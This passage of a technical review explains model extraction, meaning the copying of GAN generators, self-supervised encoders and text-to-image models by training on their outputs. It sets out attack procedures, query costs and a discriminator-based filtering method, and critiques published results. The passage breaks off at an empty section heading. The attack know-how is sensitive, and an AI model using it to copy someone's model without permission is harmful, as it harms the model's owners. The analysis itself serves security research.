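# Extraction of GAN generators and self-supervised encoders, and what it means for their owners

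## GAN generators, self-supervised encoders and how a model is copied through its outputs

Model extraction is training a copy of a machine-learning model on the model's outputs, without access to its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. The attacker sends inputs to the original model, called the victim, usually through a paid online interface, and trains the copy on the answers. Each exchange of an input for an answer is a query. Researchers first extracted classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The generators of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which return images, and self-supervised encoders, which return lists of numbers that describe an input, can be copied in the same way.

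### How a GAN yields a generator

A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set rather than from $G$. Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likens the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

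Each network has its own cost, which training pushes down. The discriminator's is

$$J_D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\log D(x) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training images and $\mathbb{E}_z$ the average over latent codes. The cost is 0 if $D$ gives every real image a 1 and every generated image a 0. A discriminator that cannot separate them outputs ½ throughout and pays $\log 2$, about 0.69.

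The obvious cost for the generator is $-J_D$, so that one network's loss is the other's gain, and the theory of GANs mostly assumes this. It works poorly in practice. Early in training the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before squashing to the range 0 to 1) is $-D$, which is then close to zero. The generator gets almost no signal at the moment it most needs one. The usual remedy is a different cost,

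$$J_G = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log D(G(z))$$

for which the corresponding slope is proportional to $1-D$, and so is large when the discriminator is winning.

Each training step draws a small batch of real images and a small batch of latent codes, computes both losses, and adjusts each network's weights to reduce its own loss. Only the discriminator receives the real images. The generator learns from the gradient passed back through $D$, so everything it encodes about the training set came through the discriminator. In theory, training converges when generated images follow the same distribution as the training images and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. Real training runs stop short of that point, and Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, observe that the discriminator often performs its task better than the generator performs its own.

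After training, owners deploy the generator and usually discard the discriminator, because $G$ alone produces the images customers want. This matters to an attacker because the discriminator retains information about the training data that the generator never fully learned. Some GANs replace most or all of the random input with a picture, for example to turn a satellite photograph into a map or a sketch into a photograph. The customer's input then determines much more of the output.

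### How a self-supervised encoder learns without labels

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (also called an embedding or a representation). A good encoder gives similar inputs vectors that are close together, so that a simple program can make good use of them. The older way to get an encoder was to train a classifier on millions of hand-labelled images. Self-supervised learning instead takes its training signal from unlabelled data.

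The standard example for images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from a few plain parts. The program takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered views of each, by cropping at random and resizing, distorting the colours and blurring. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns each view into a vector $h$, of 2,048 numbers in the case of the common ResNet-50 network, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers. (This $z$ has nothing to do with a GAN's latent code.) For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

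$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The sum goes over all $2N-1$ other views in the batch, including the true partner $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant; the smaller it is, the more the loss depends on the few wrong views that most resemble view $i$. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner from the other views, and the loss is small when that probability is near one. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each view has one partner and 8,190 wrong candidates, and an encoder that gave them all the same similarity would have a loss of $\log 8191$, about 9. Training minimises the average loss over all partner pairs, in both orders.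 This is a contrastive loss.

The choice of alterations matters a lot. Two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjecture that a network given only crops learns this shortcut and little else, which would explain why cropping together with colour distortion stood out among the combinations they tried. Training with a projection head also improves $h$, the layer before it. SimCLR then discards the head and keeps the encoder, so here too the owner has one part used only in training and another that is deployed.

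A linear classifier trained on SimCLR's vectors reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels in the ordinary way. Several related methods pair and compare views differently, but their trained encoders also give nearly the same vector for a picture and an altered version of it. The StolenEncoder attack uses this property to save queries.

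### Buying feature vectors

Encoder as a service is the sale of feature vectors through a paid interface while the encoder stays private. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with the older classifier service, in which the provider has already trained a classifier for some task, and the customer sends a picture and receives a predicted label. An encoder service lets the customer choose the task. To recognise traffic signs, for example, a customer sends in sign photographs without their labels and stores the vectors that come back. The customer then trains a small classifier, often a single linear layer, on the vectors and labels, using an ordinary computer. Every new photograph must also go through the service, because the small classifier accepts only vectors. Traffic-sign recognition is then called a downstream task, and the small model a downstream classifier.

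The customer pays for the vectors used to train a downstream classifier and for those used to test it. Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai, an image-recognition company, $931.60 to do both with its encoder on four small image collections. Ordinary use of the service thus consists of sending thousands of pictures and saving the vectors, which is also what an attacker does.

### Copying through queries, and what sets it apart

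An intruder who steals a model's weights file has an exact copy of the model and needs neither queries nor training. Protecting the file is a matter of ordinary computer security. Extraction instead trains a new network on outputs obtained through the interface that the owner opened to customers, and the result is an approximation whose quality depends on the queries. Distillation also trains one network on another's outputs, typically so that a company can run a smaller and cheaper version of its own large model. The training procedure may be identical in both cases, and then the only difference is whether the owner gave permission.

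Hu and Pang trace extraction back to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 attacked logistic regressions, decision trees, support vector machines and shallow neural networks. The simplest of these models are easy to extract. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs computes $w \cdot x + b$ and converts the result into a probability $p$. Anyone who receives $p$ can reverse this, since $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$, so each query gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. With $d+1$ independent queries, the attacker can solve for the model. If the service returns only "yes" or "no", each query gives an inequality, and the attacker needs far more queries to determine the weights. Tramèr and colleagues proposed returning class labels without probabilities as one defence.

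An attacker can copy a deep network by training a new model on pairs of queries and the network's answers. By 2020, Jagielski and colleagues had done this to an image classifier trained on billions of Instagram pictures. Krishna and colleagues extracted language models built on BERT, a public text encoder, and their copies performed only slightly worse than the originals. This work distinguished the aim of matching the original's accuracy on a test set from the aim of also reproducing its mistakes. Most of it concerned models that return a label or a few scores.

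One answer from a generator or an encoder is a good deal larger.

| Victim | What the attacker sends | What one query returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, labels only | an image | one category; with 1,000 categories, at most about 10 bits |
| Classifier with scores | an image | one number per category, for example 10 |
| GAN generator | a latent code, or a request for an image | a whole image: 12,288 pixel values at 64 × 64 in colour, over 3 million at 1024 × 1024 |
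| Self-supervised encoder | an image | a vector, commonly of 512 or 2,048 numbers |

Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, hypothesise that this larger leak makes encoders more vulnerable than classifiers. The output sizes alone don't prove it, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, the entries of a feature vector may do so too, and the copy has to match all the numbers that the attacker receives. The better argument is that a label gives one fact about one picture, while the owner's customers use a feature vector for many different tasks, so an attacker who learns to reproduce the vectors can use them for all of those tasks.

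Copying a classifier or an encoder requires suitable inputs, but an attacker can copy a generator without supplying any images, because each image it outputs is already a training example for another generator. If the owner has published a large batch of generated images, the attacker doesn't even need access to the generator's interface.

### Measuring how good a copy is

There is no test set on which a generator is right or wrong, so researchers compare collections of images. The usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. One passes both collections through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer computes for each image. Each collection is now a cloud of points. One takes the mean $m$ and the covariance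 matrix $C$ of each cloud, treats the clouds as Gaussian, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With one feature in place of 2,048 this reduces to $(m_1-m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the spreads. (Hu and Pang print the first term without its square, presumably a slip.) Lower is closer. To give a sense of the scale, Heusel and colleagues improved a GAN for celebrity faces from 21.4 to 12.5 by training its two networks at different speeds.

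A copied generator can be measured by the distance between its images and the victim's, or between its images and the victim's training data. The second distance is usually larger, because the copy adds its own errors to the victim's. Hu and Pang call closeness to the victim "accuracy" and closeness to the training data "fidelity". This can mislead readers used to classifiers, where fidelity means closeness to the victim, including its faults.

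FID has well-known weaknesses. It compares only means and covariances, and *FLD+* (2024) shows that a mixture of four Gaussians gets a distance of exactly 0 from a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance. In practice, the Inception features of standard image collections fail tests for being Gaussian, according to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026). Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, collects further complaints. The score depends on how the images were resized and compressed. It is also biased at any finite sample size, and because this bias differs between models, it can reverse a ranking. A single number cannot show whether a generator makes poor pictures or good pictures of too few kinds. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered FID substantially without improving any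 pictures, by choosing generated images so that Inception's predicted ImageNet categories for them matched its predictions for the real ones.

For extraction, FID's most worrying limitation is probably that it compares only means and covariances. A copy that misses the victim's rarer images may still have a low FID, and small differences in FID between two copies mean little. FID also doesn't measure whether the copy makes the same image as the victim from the same latent code, so two generators could produce the same images from completely different latent codes and score 0.

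Copied encoders are judged by downstream accuracy. The tester freezes the encoder, trains a linear layer on its vectors for a labelled task, and measures the share of test images the layer classifies correctly. Chen and colleagues call this figure a "proxy" for the quality of the representation. The tester then compares the victim's accuracy with the copy's over several tasks.

Accuracy on downstream tasks is a good measure of an encoder's usefulness, which is what a buyer of vectors cares about, provided the tasks aren't so easy that a mediocre encoder passes them. It is a weak measure of how closely a copy resembles the original. Dziedzic and colleagues had a copy that beat its victim on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, by 67.3% to 65.1%, but the extra two points didn't make it more like the original. Accuracy can also stay the same when the vectors change. If every vector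 of an encoder is multiplied by the same invertible matrix, the numbers can change beyond recognition, yet any linear classifier on the old vectors has an exact equivalent on the new ones. Liu and colleagues reason, sensibly, that a copy with nearly the same vectors as the victim will support nearly the same downstream accuracy. But similar accuracy doesn't imply similar vectors, so accuracy alone can't prove that a suspect encoder is a copy.

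### What the attacker knows

In nearly all of this research, the attacker has the access of a paying customer, who can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. The attacker pays per query, so attacks that use fewer queries are cheaper. Other assumptions about the attacker vary. Hu and Pang's basic attacker does not know the victim's architecture (the layout of its network) and either queries the generator or collects images that the owner has released. They also study better-informed attackers, who hold part of the real training data or even the discriminator. Access to the discriminator is a strong assumption because owners seldom deploy it, and it fits a leak better than ordinary customer access.

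To copy an encoder, an attacker needs a query set, which is a set of images to send to it. Liu and colleagues consider query sets drawn from the victim's training data, sets of the same kind that do not overlap with it, and sets of a different kind. The first is possible when the owner trained on public images from the internet, which anyone can download. If the encoder's architecture is secret, their attacker picks a reasonably powerful one, such as ResNet-34. The attacker also does not need to know which self-supervised method the owner used, because the attack does not repeat that training.

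## Copying an image generator from its samples

In 2021, Hu and Pang trained new GANs on images generated by existing ones and evaluated the copies across two GAN architectures and two image datasets. The attack is simple, but the measurements are harder to interpret, and a few of them don't support the paper's conclusions.

### Training a GAN on another GAN's images

The attacker gathers about 50,000 images generated by the victim model, either through its interface or from a published batch. The attacker then picks a GAN design and trains both of its networks from random weights in the ordinary way, using the victim's images in place of real photographs. After training, the attacker keeps the generator.

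Training produces many intermediate versions, called snapshots, and the attacker has to choose one. Hu and Pang keep the snapshot with the lowest FID between its images and the victim's, which an attacker can compute because they have both sets. The FID to the victim's training photographs would often be more interesting, but an outsider without the photographs can't compute it, so Hu and Pang use the same rule even when the aim is to get close to the photographs.

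The attack never uses the latent codes, even though someone who has queried the interface holds 50,000 pairs of code and image. The copy therefore does not learn which code produces which image, so the same code will give one face from the victim and an unrelated face from the copy. Hu and Pang call their best result "a perfect extraction attack", which could be true only of the range of images, not of the function that turns codes into images.

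Hu and Pang argue that 50,000 images are enough to copy a generator because a generator is easier to learn than real photographs are. It is a fixed function of a few hundred random numbers (256 for one of their victim models, 512 for the other), whereas real photographs come from a far more complicated process. Their results support this.

### Two distances, and two things to steal

Let $p_r$ be the distribution of the victim's training photographs, $p_g$ the distribution of the victim's generated images, and $\tilde{p}_g$ the distribution of the copy's images. The attacker can aim for a small $\mathrm{FID}(\tilde{p}_g, p_g)$, the distance to the victim, or a small $\mathrm{FID}(\tilde{p}_g, p_r)$, the distance to the training data. These aims differ because $p_g$ does not equal $p_r$ in real GANs, so a copy can come very close to the victim while keeping all of the victim's faults.

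These aims suit different attackers. A rival who wants to sell the same product needs images like the victim's. Someone who wants the owner's photographs, or a generator as good as those photographs would allow, cares about $p_r$, and the victim's images are only a flawed substitute for those photographs.

The preprint's names for these distances, "accuracy" and "fidelity", clash with the usage for classifiers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (Hu and Pang, 2021), the version published at a security conference that December, swaps the two names, which removes the clash. The attack figures are the same in both versions, so "an accuracy of 1.02" from the preprint and "an accuracy of 4.93" from the conference paper describe the same copy.

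### Four pairings of victim and copy

An attacker usually doesn't know the victim's architecture, so Hu and Pang tested every pairing of two architectures, SNGAN and PGGAN, as victim and copy. SNGAN rescales the weights of its layers to keep training stable. PGGAN, the stronger of the two, starts training on tiny images and gradually adds layers for finer detail. They also use different loss functions. The training sets were CelebA, with 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and LSUN-Church, with 126,277 photographs of churches, all reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Each victim trained on a whole collection, and each copy trained on 50,000 images generated by its victim.

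| Victim | Copy | Pictures | Victim to training data | Copy to victim | Copy to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | faces | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | faces | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| PGGAN | PGGAN | churches | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | churches | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | faces | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | faces | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
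| SNGAN | PGGAN | churches | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | churches | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

A PGGAN trained on all the real faces ended at a distance of 3.40 from them. The same design, trained on a quarter as many faces generated by the victim, ended at a distance of 1.02 from the victim. This is the best evidence that a generator is easier to learn than photographs.

The copy's design matters more than the victim's. Every PGGAN copy lies within 2.21 of its victim, and no SNGAN copy comes closer than 4.49. A strong design helps the attacker, but matching the victim's design doesn't seem to help in itself. PGGAN copied SNGAN far better than another SNGAN did, and the worst copy in the table has the same design as its victim. These results contradict, as a general rule, Hu and Pang's remark that an attack goes worse when the attacker does not use the victim's architecture. Keeping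 the architecture secret therefore probably gives an owner little protection.

Hu and Pang think attackers in practice will most likely use a weaker model to copy a stronger one, as when SNGAN copies PGGAN. On faces, this copy's distance from the training data was 9.29, fairly close to the 7.60 reached by an SNGAN trained directly on all the real faces.

In every row the copy is further from the training data than its victim is. FID is the square of a distance, so if the copy's errors in imitating the victim were unrelated to the victim's own errors, the two FIDs would roughly add, as squares do in Pythagoras' theorem. For PGGAN copying PGGAN on faces the sum would be 1.02 + 3.40 = 4.42, but the measured value is 4.93. For SNGAN copying SNGAN on churches the sum would be 21.48, but the measured value is 30.04. The measured value exceeds the sum in seven of the eight rows, so the copy tends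 to err in the same direction as the victim, and by more.

Hu and Pang found the same pattern with another method. They passed the training photographs through the Inception network, grouped the resulting vectors into 30 clusters, and calculated the share of pictures in each cluster. Then they did the same with 50,000 images from the victim and 50,000 from each copy. The victim tended to make too many of the kinds of picture that were common in the training data and too few of the rare kinds, and the copies exaggerated both errors. Hu and Pang summarise the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical. Multiplied by 1,000, the divergence from the training data was 4.14 for the PGGAN victim trained on faces, 9.10 for its PGGAN copy and 15.95 for its SNGAN copy. It was 16.36 for an SNGAN victim and 34.12 for its SNGAN copy.

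A copy of a copy would probably lean further in the same direction, though this doesn't necessarily follow. In their 2025 follow-up, *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing*, Hu and Pang made chains of four successive SNGAN copies, but they used them to test a detector for stolen models.

### More queries

Hu and Pang tested how the number of images affects the copy, using a PGGAN trained on faces as the victim and between 10,000 and 90,000 images to train each copy. With 10,000, the SNGAN copy was at a distance of more than 10 from both the victim and the training data. They conclude that an owner who releases only a few images is relatively safe. The table gives the distance to the training data for larger numbers of images and for attackers who hold some of the real photographs.

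| Design of the copy | 50,000 queries | 70,000 queries | 90,000 queries | 50,000 queries and 10% of the real data | and 20% | and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 4.93 | 4.65 | 4.44 | 4.54 | 4.15 | 3.78 |
| SNGAN | 9.29 | 8.38 | 7.38 | 8.16 | 7.02 | 6.59 |

For the PGGAN copy, the gains shrink from 0.28 for the first extra 20,000 images to 0.21 for the next 20,000. Hu and Pang call this saturation. They correctly explain that more images bring the copy closer to the victim, but the victim is itself 3.40 from the photographs, and its images can't correct its own errors. So a perfect copy with unlimited queries would reach 3.40.

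"Saturation" overstates the data, though. Between 50,000 and 90,000 images, the PGGAN copy closed about a third of its remaining gap to 3.40. The SNGAN copy did not slow down, gaining 0.91 and then 1.00. At 90,000 images it scored 7.38, slightly better than the 7.60 that SNGAN reached as a victim trained on all 202,599 real photographs. Chance or training settings could explain so small a difference. Still, an attacker with a mediocre network and a strong victim to query seems to lose little by not having the real data.

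Hu and Pang illustrate the limit with a toy problem where the errors are visible. The training data are points in a plane from 25 round clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The victim is a small GAN with four layers in each network. A generated point counts as "high-quality" if it lies within four standard deviations, 0.2, of its cluster's centre. By calculation, about 3 in 10,000 genuine points fail this test. Of the victim's points, 94.36% passed in a sample of 5,000, 94.31% in 10,000 and 94.15% in 50,000.

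The example shows that a generator makes things its training data do not contain, here points in the empty space between the clusters. A copy trained on these points will learn to put some there too. Hu and Pang add that "the more we query, the more bad-quality samples we obtain", and that this affects the attack. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021), repeats the point more strongly and advises attackers to control how much data they collect. The percentages don't support this. With 5,000 points the margin of sampling error is about a third of a percentage point, larger than the drop from 94.36 to 94.15. Roughly one point in seventeen is bad however many are collected, so extra queries also bring more good points. The face experiments showed no harm from extra images up to 90,000, only smaller gains for one of the two copies.

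Cost hardly limits the attack at this scale. In the conference version, Hu and Pang use the price of Google's Cloud Vision service ($1.50 per 1,000 queries, with the first 1,000 free each month) to estimate a cost of $13.50 for 10,000 queries and $133.50 for 90,000. This is a guess by analogy, because Cloud Vision analyses images rather than generating them. Image generation may well cost much more, but even at twenty times the price, 90,000 queries would cost less than $3,000.

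An attacker may also not know the distribution from which the owner drew latent codes during training. Hu and Pang tested this case on a PGGAN victim trained with codes from a standard Gaussian, which they queried with codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The attack worked about as well as it did with Gaussian codes. The PGGAN copy's distance from the victim was 0.98 instead of 1.02, and the SNGAN copy's was 4.29 instead of 4.49.

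This may be partly due to the choice of victim. The standard PGGAN rescales every latent code to the same length before using it, and with 512 independent entries, the rescaled codes look much alike whether they were drawn from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. A generator without that step might react more strongly to codes of the wrong length. The issue does not arise when the service draws the codes itself and the customer only requests an image.

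### Adding some of the real photographs

For the copy to match the training data more closely than the victim's images allow, the attacker needs another source of information. Hu and Pang first suppose that the attacker has some of the victim's training photographs. The attacker trains the copy on 50,000 generated images, then continues training with the photographs added.

With 10% of CelebA (20,259 photographs), the PGGAN copy improved from 4.93 to 4.54. With 20% it reached 4.15, and with 30% it reached 3.78, close to the victim's own 3.40. The photographs helped most where the copy was worst. An SNGAN copy of an SNGAN trained on faces improved from 17.32 to 11.04 with 10% of the photographs and to 7.89 with 30%. On churches, too, the first 10% brought the largest improvement.

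Part of this comes from having more images. When the totals are about equal, 50,000 generated images plus 20,259 photographs give 4.54 for PGGAN and 8.16 for SNGAN, against 4.65 and 8.38 for about 70,000 generated images. The difference grows with 20% of the photographs, which gives 4.15 and 7.02, against 4.44 and 7.38 for 90,000 generated images. So photographs help more than generated images, but not by much until there are many of them.

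Images from the victim seem to help a good deal even when the thief already has 60,000 of the owner's photographs. In the 2025 follow-up, Hu and Pang trained an SNGAN on 60,000 CelebA faces alone, and its distance to those faces was 11.62. The SNGAN copy trained on 30% of the photographs plus 50,000 images from the PGGAN victim reached 6.59. This is only a rough comparison, because the two results come from different training runs and are measured against different sets of real faces.

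The conference version of the 2021 paper omits these experiments with photographs alone and goes directly to an attacker who has both photographs and the victim's discriminator.

### Filtering images with the victim's discriminator

The discriminator is useful to a thief because of what it ends up estimating. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x) + p_g(x)}$$

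and a little algebra turns this into $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_r/p_g$. The ratio is large for an image that is more common among the photographs than among the generator's images, and small for one that the generator makes too often. Anyone who has the discriminator can therefore throw out some of the images that the generator overproduces. What remains lies closer to the photographs than the raw output does.

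Hu and Pang filter with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from one distribution by accepting or rejecting samples from another. The attacker begins by correcting the discriminator's scores, since many discriminators return a raw number and not a probability. For this, the attacker fits a logistic regression $C$ that separates the scores of some real photographs from the scores of some generated images. Each filtered image then comes from a short chain:

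1. Start with one of the real photographs as the current image $x$.
2. Ask the victim for a new image $x'$ and compute $r(x') = \dfrac{C(D(x'))}{1 - C(D(x'))}$, and $r(x)$ likewise.
3. Replace $x$ with $x'$ with probability $\min\big(1, r(x')/r(x)\big)$. If the current image has a ratio of 2 and the new one a ratio of 0.5, the new image takes over one time in four.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, then keep the current image, unless it is still the photograph from step 1.

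The attacker runs the chain to collect 50,000 images and trains the copy on them. The full version of the attack then adds the photographs to the training set. Hu and Pang fix the photographs at 10% of the training data.

The filter increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Each chain uses $K$ images from the victim to yield at most one, so 50,000 filtered images need at least $50{,}000 \times K$ queries. If $K$ were 100, the minimum would be 5 million queries, or about $7,500 at the Cloud Vision price. An owner who monitors each customer's usage would see a hundred times as many queries as without the filter. Hu and Pang acknowledge this increase, but they compare the attacks by the number of images that survive the filter.

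In the toy problem the filter raised the share of good points from 94.15% to 95.64%, removing about a quarter of the bad ones. For faces and churches Hu and Pang plot the FIDs and report that filtering helped, most of all when the victim was an SNGAN, which makes more bad images to remove. They also give figures for a PGGAN copying a PGGAN, using the 30 clusters again. Here are the divergences from the training data, in thousandths:

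| Images that the copy trained on | Faces | Churches |
|---|---|---|
| (the victim itself) | 4.14 | 14.78 |
| Plain queries | 9.10 | 19.14 |
| Filtered images | 8.17 | 19.89 |
| Plain queries and some real photographs | 8.21 | 16.95 |
| Filtered images and some real photographs | 7.53 | 18.65 |

On faces, the discriminator filter and the photographs helped about equally, and using both worked best. On churches, the filter made results slightly worse, and a thief with photographs did better without it. The conference version omits the row for plain queries and photographs, so the combined attack looks like a clear improvement in both columns. Clusters are a coarse measure and these are small differences between single training runs, so I would not conclude that the filter is useless, but its benefit is uncertain when the victim is strong.

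The scenario is also odd because a leaked discriminator would probably be in a training file, and such files usually store the generator too. A thief who had both networks would have no reason to copy the generator from its samples.

### A StyleGAN copy as a starting point for other pictures

A copied generator makes only the kinds of images the original makes, so an attacker who wants images of kitchens gains little by copying a generator of bedrooms. Hu and Pang therefore tested whether a copy could be a useful starting point for training on other kinds of images.

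Hu and Pang copied StyleGAN, a 2019 GAN that its developers had trained on more than 3 million bedroom photographs at 256 × 256 pixels. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, was 2.65 between StyleGAN's images and its training data. Hu and Pang trained a PGGAN on 50,000 of StyleGAN's images. The copy's images had an FID of 4.12 from StyleGAN's and 6.97 from the photographs. They then started training on two other collections from the copy's weights, and compared the results with a PGGAN that started from random weights.

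| New collection | Photographs | FID from random weights | FID starting from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Kitchen | 50,000 | 8.83 | 7.59 |
| LSUN-Classroom | 168,103 | 20.34 | 16.47 |

The improvements are 14% and 19%. The developers of PGGAN had reported 20.36 for classrooms, so the starting figure is no straw man.

The experiment lacks a comparison with a PGGAN first trained on real bedroom photographs. Any network that has already learned to draw the walls, windows and lighting of furnished rooms should have an advantage in learning to draw classrooms, and the bedroom photographs are public. If a PGGAN pre-trained on 50,000 of them had also reached 16.47, the gain would come from pre-training on bedrooms, and the theft would have added nothing. The result shows that a stolen generator can be useful beyond its own subject, but it remains unknown how much of that usefulness came from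 the victim. An owner whose training photographs are private has more to lose here than the owner of a bedroom generator.

### How far the GAN results carry

Apart from the bedroom experiment, all of this work used 64 × 64 pixel images and victims that generated one kind of subject. In their 2025 follow-up, Hu and Pang again used 50,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, which they regard as a good trade-off between cost and performance, and added newer designs for the copies, including StyleGAN2. In one run, an SNGAN copied another SNGAN trained on 20,000 faces, and its distance to the victim fell from 22 to 2 over successive snapshots, so the attack evidently still works on victims of this size.

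Little in the basic attack depends on the victim being a GAN, because the copy trains only on the victim's images. The filter, however, needs a discriminator, and the diffusion models that have since replaced GANs for much of image generation ordinarily train without one. The 50,000 samples that were enough for faces or churches are also unlikely to be enough for a model that draws anything a customer can describe, because they could not cover its much larger range of images.

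### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using a trained network to estimate what to remove at each step. The customer receives only the finished image. One can train a new diffusion model on these images, as Hu and Pang did with GANs.

*DKDM* (2024) includes an experiment of this kind, though its aim is legitimate compression. The owner of a large diffusion model, the teacher, wants a smaller one, the student, without going back to the original data. The teacher generates as many images as the original collection held, and a student with random initial weights trains on them in the normal way. At 256 × 256 pixels, the students reached FIDs of 15.36 on CelebA-HQ and 16.32 on FFHQ, both collections of faces. These FIDs are much higher than those in Hu and Pang's tables, but the students were smaller than their teachers by design,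 and FIDs from different collections and image sizes aren't comparable. *DKDM* also tries mixing in 5 to 20% of the original photographs, the same extra knowledge that Hu and Pang give their thief. It uses training on finished images as a baseline for a better method, in which the teacher takes part throughout the student's training.

Most research on distilling diffusion models relies on access to the teacher model itself, which its owner has but a customer does not. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026), for example, uses the frozen teacher to guide the student during training, though it needs no photographs or images generated in advance by the teacher. Good results under these conditions are weak evidence of what an outsider could do with only a set of generated images.

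Security papers on diffusion models also use "extraction" to mean recovering individual training pictures from a model. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) surveys those attacks, which expose training data but do not copy the model.

### Text-to-image models and the harvesting of their outputs

The best-known commercial generators now take a written prompt. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution*, describe an attack in which the thief writes prompts, sends them to a commercial model and trains another model on the resulting images. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) also lists training a rival generator on a model's images among the misuses that an owner should expect.

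*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the most exact description of the attack. The attacker collects $N$ pairs of a prompt $p_i$ and the image $x_i$ that the closed model returned for it. The attacker then fine-tunes a public text-to-image model on these pairs, that is, continues its training on them, instead of training a model from random weights. A public model can already draw most things, so the pairs only have to teach it what the closed model does differently, and the attacker largely avoids having to collect enough images to cover everything. The paper's experiments test only whether the fine-tuned model picks up the closed model's visual style. Copying a style harms an owner who sells it, but it is much less than copying the whole model.

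Model builders now routinely train on the outputs of closed generators. A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), calls this "a rapidly dominant paradigm" and names OpenAI's GPT-4o, gpt-image-1 and DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as the sources. For example, *Echo-4o* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Sun Yat-sen University, describes generating about 180,000 images with GPT-4o and using them to fine-tune Bagel, an open model that handles both text and images. The researchers published the images, and other open models, such as OmniGen2 and BLIP3-o, also improved on several measures after training on them. One reason they give for preferring GPT-4o's images to photographs is that generated images can fill gaps in collections of real ones.

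*Echo-4o* uses nearly the same procedure as Hu and Pang's attack, with 180,000 images instead of 50,000. But Hu and Pang measure how far the copy is from the victim, while *Echo-4o* measures whether an open model has improved. A model can improve a lot on benchmarks while its images remain easy to tell from GPT-4o's. The gains therefore show that a closed model's outputs are valuable to a competitor, but not how much of GPT-4o the competitor has copied.

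The builders also don't seem to need the victim's architecture, which OpenAI has not published. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) applied a classifier to GPT-4o's images and concluded that the model probably produces a sequence of tokens one after another, then turns them into a picture with a diffusion component. This conclusion is based on how the outputs look, and the paper calls its fuller account of the architecture speculation. The Bagel result did not depend on knowing the architecture, much as PGGAN could copy SNGAN without sharing its design.

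Several of the harvested collections consist of edits, for which the customer supplies a picture and an instruction. According to the survey, GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M was made by sending pictures and instructions to gpt-image-1, retrying failed edits, and then having GPT-4o rewrite each instruction to match what had changed in the picture. The rewriting matters because the closed model doesn't always follow the instruction, and a model trained on the original instructions would learn to make the same mistakes.

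## Copying image-translation GANs from input and output pairs

An image-translation GAN turns one picture into another. Some perform style transfer, such as redrawing a selfie as an anime character, and others perform super-resolution, which enlarges a small picture and fills in plausible detail. Hu and Pang's attack did not use the latent codes behind the images it collected. With an image-translation GAN, the customer chooses the input picture and gets back the matching output, so each query yields a complete training example.

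### Why the thief's problem is easier than the owner's

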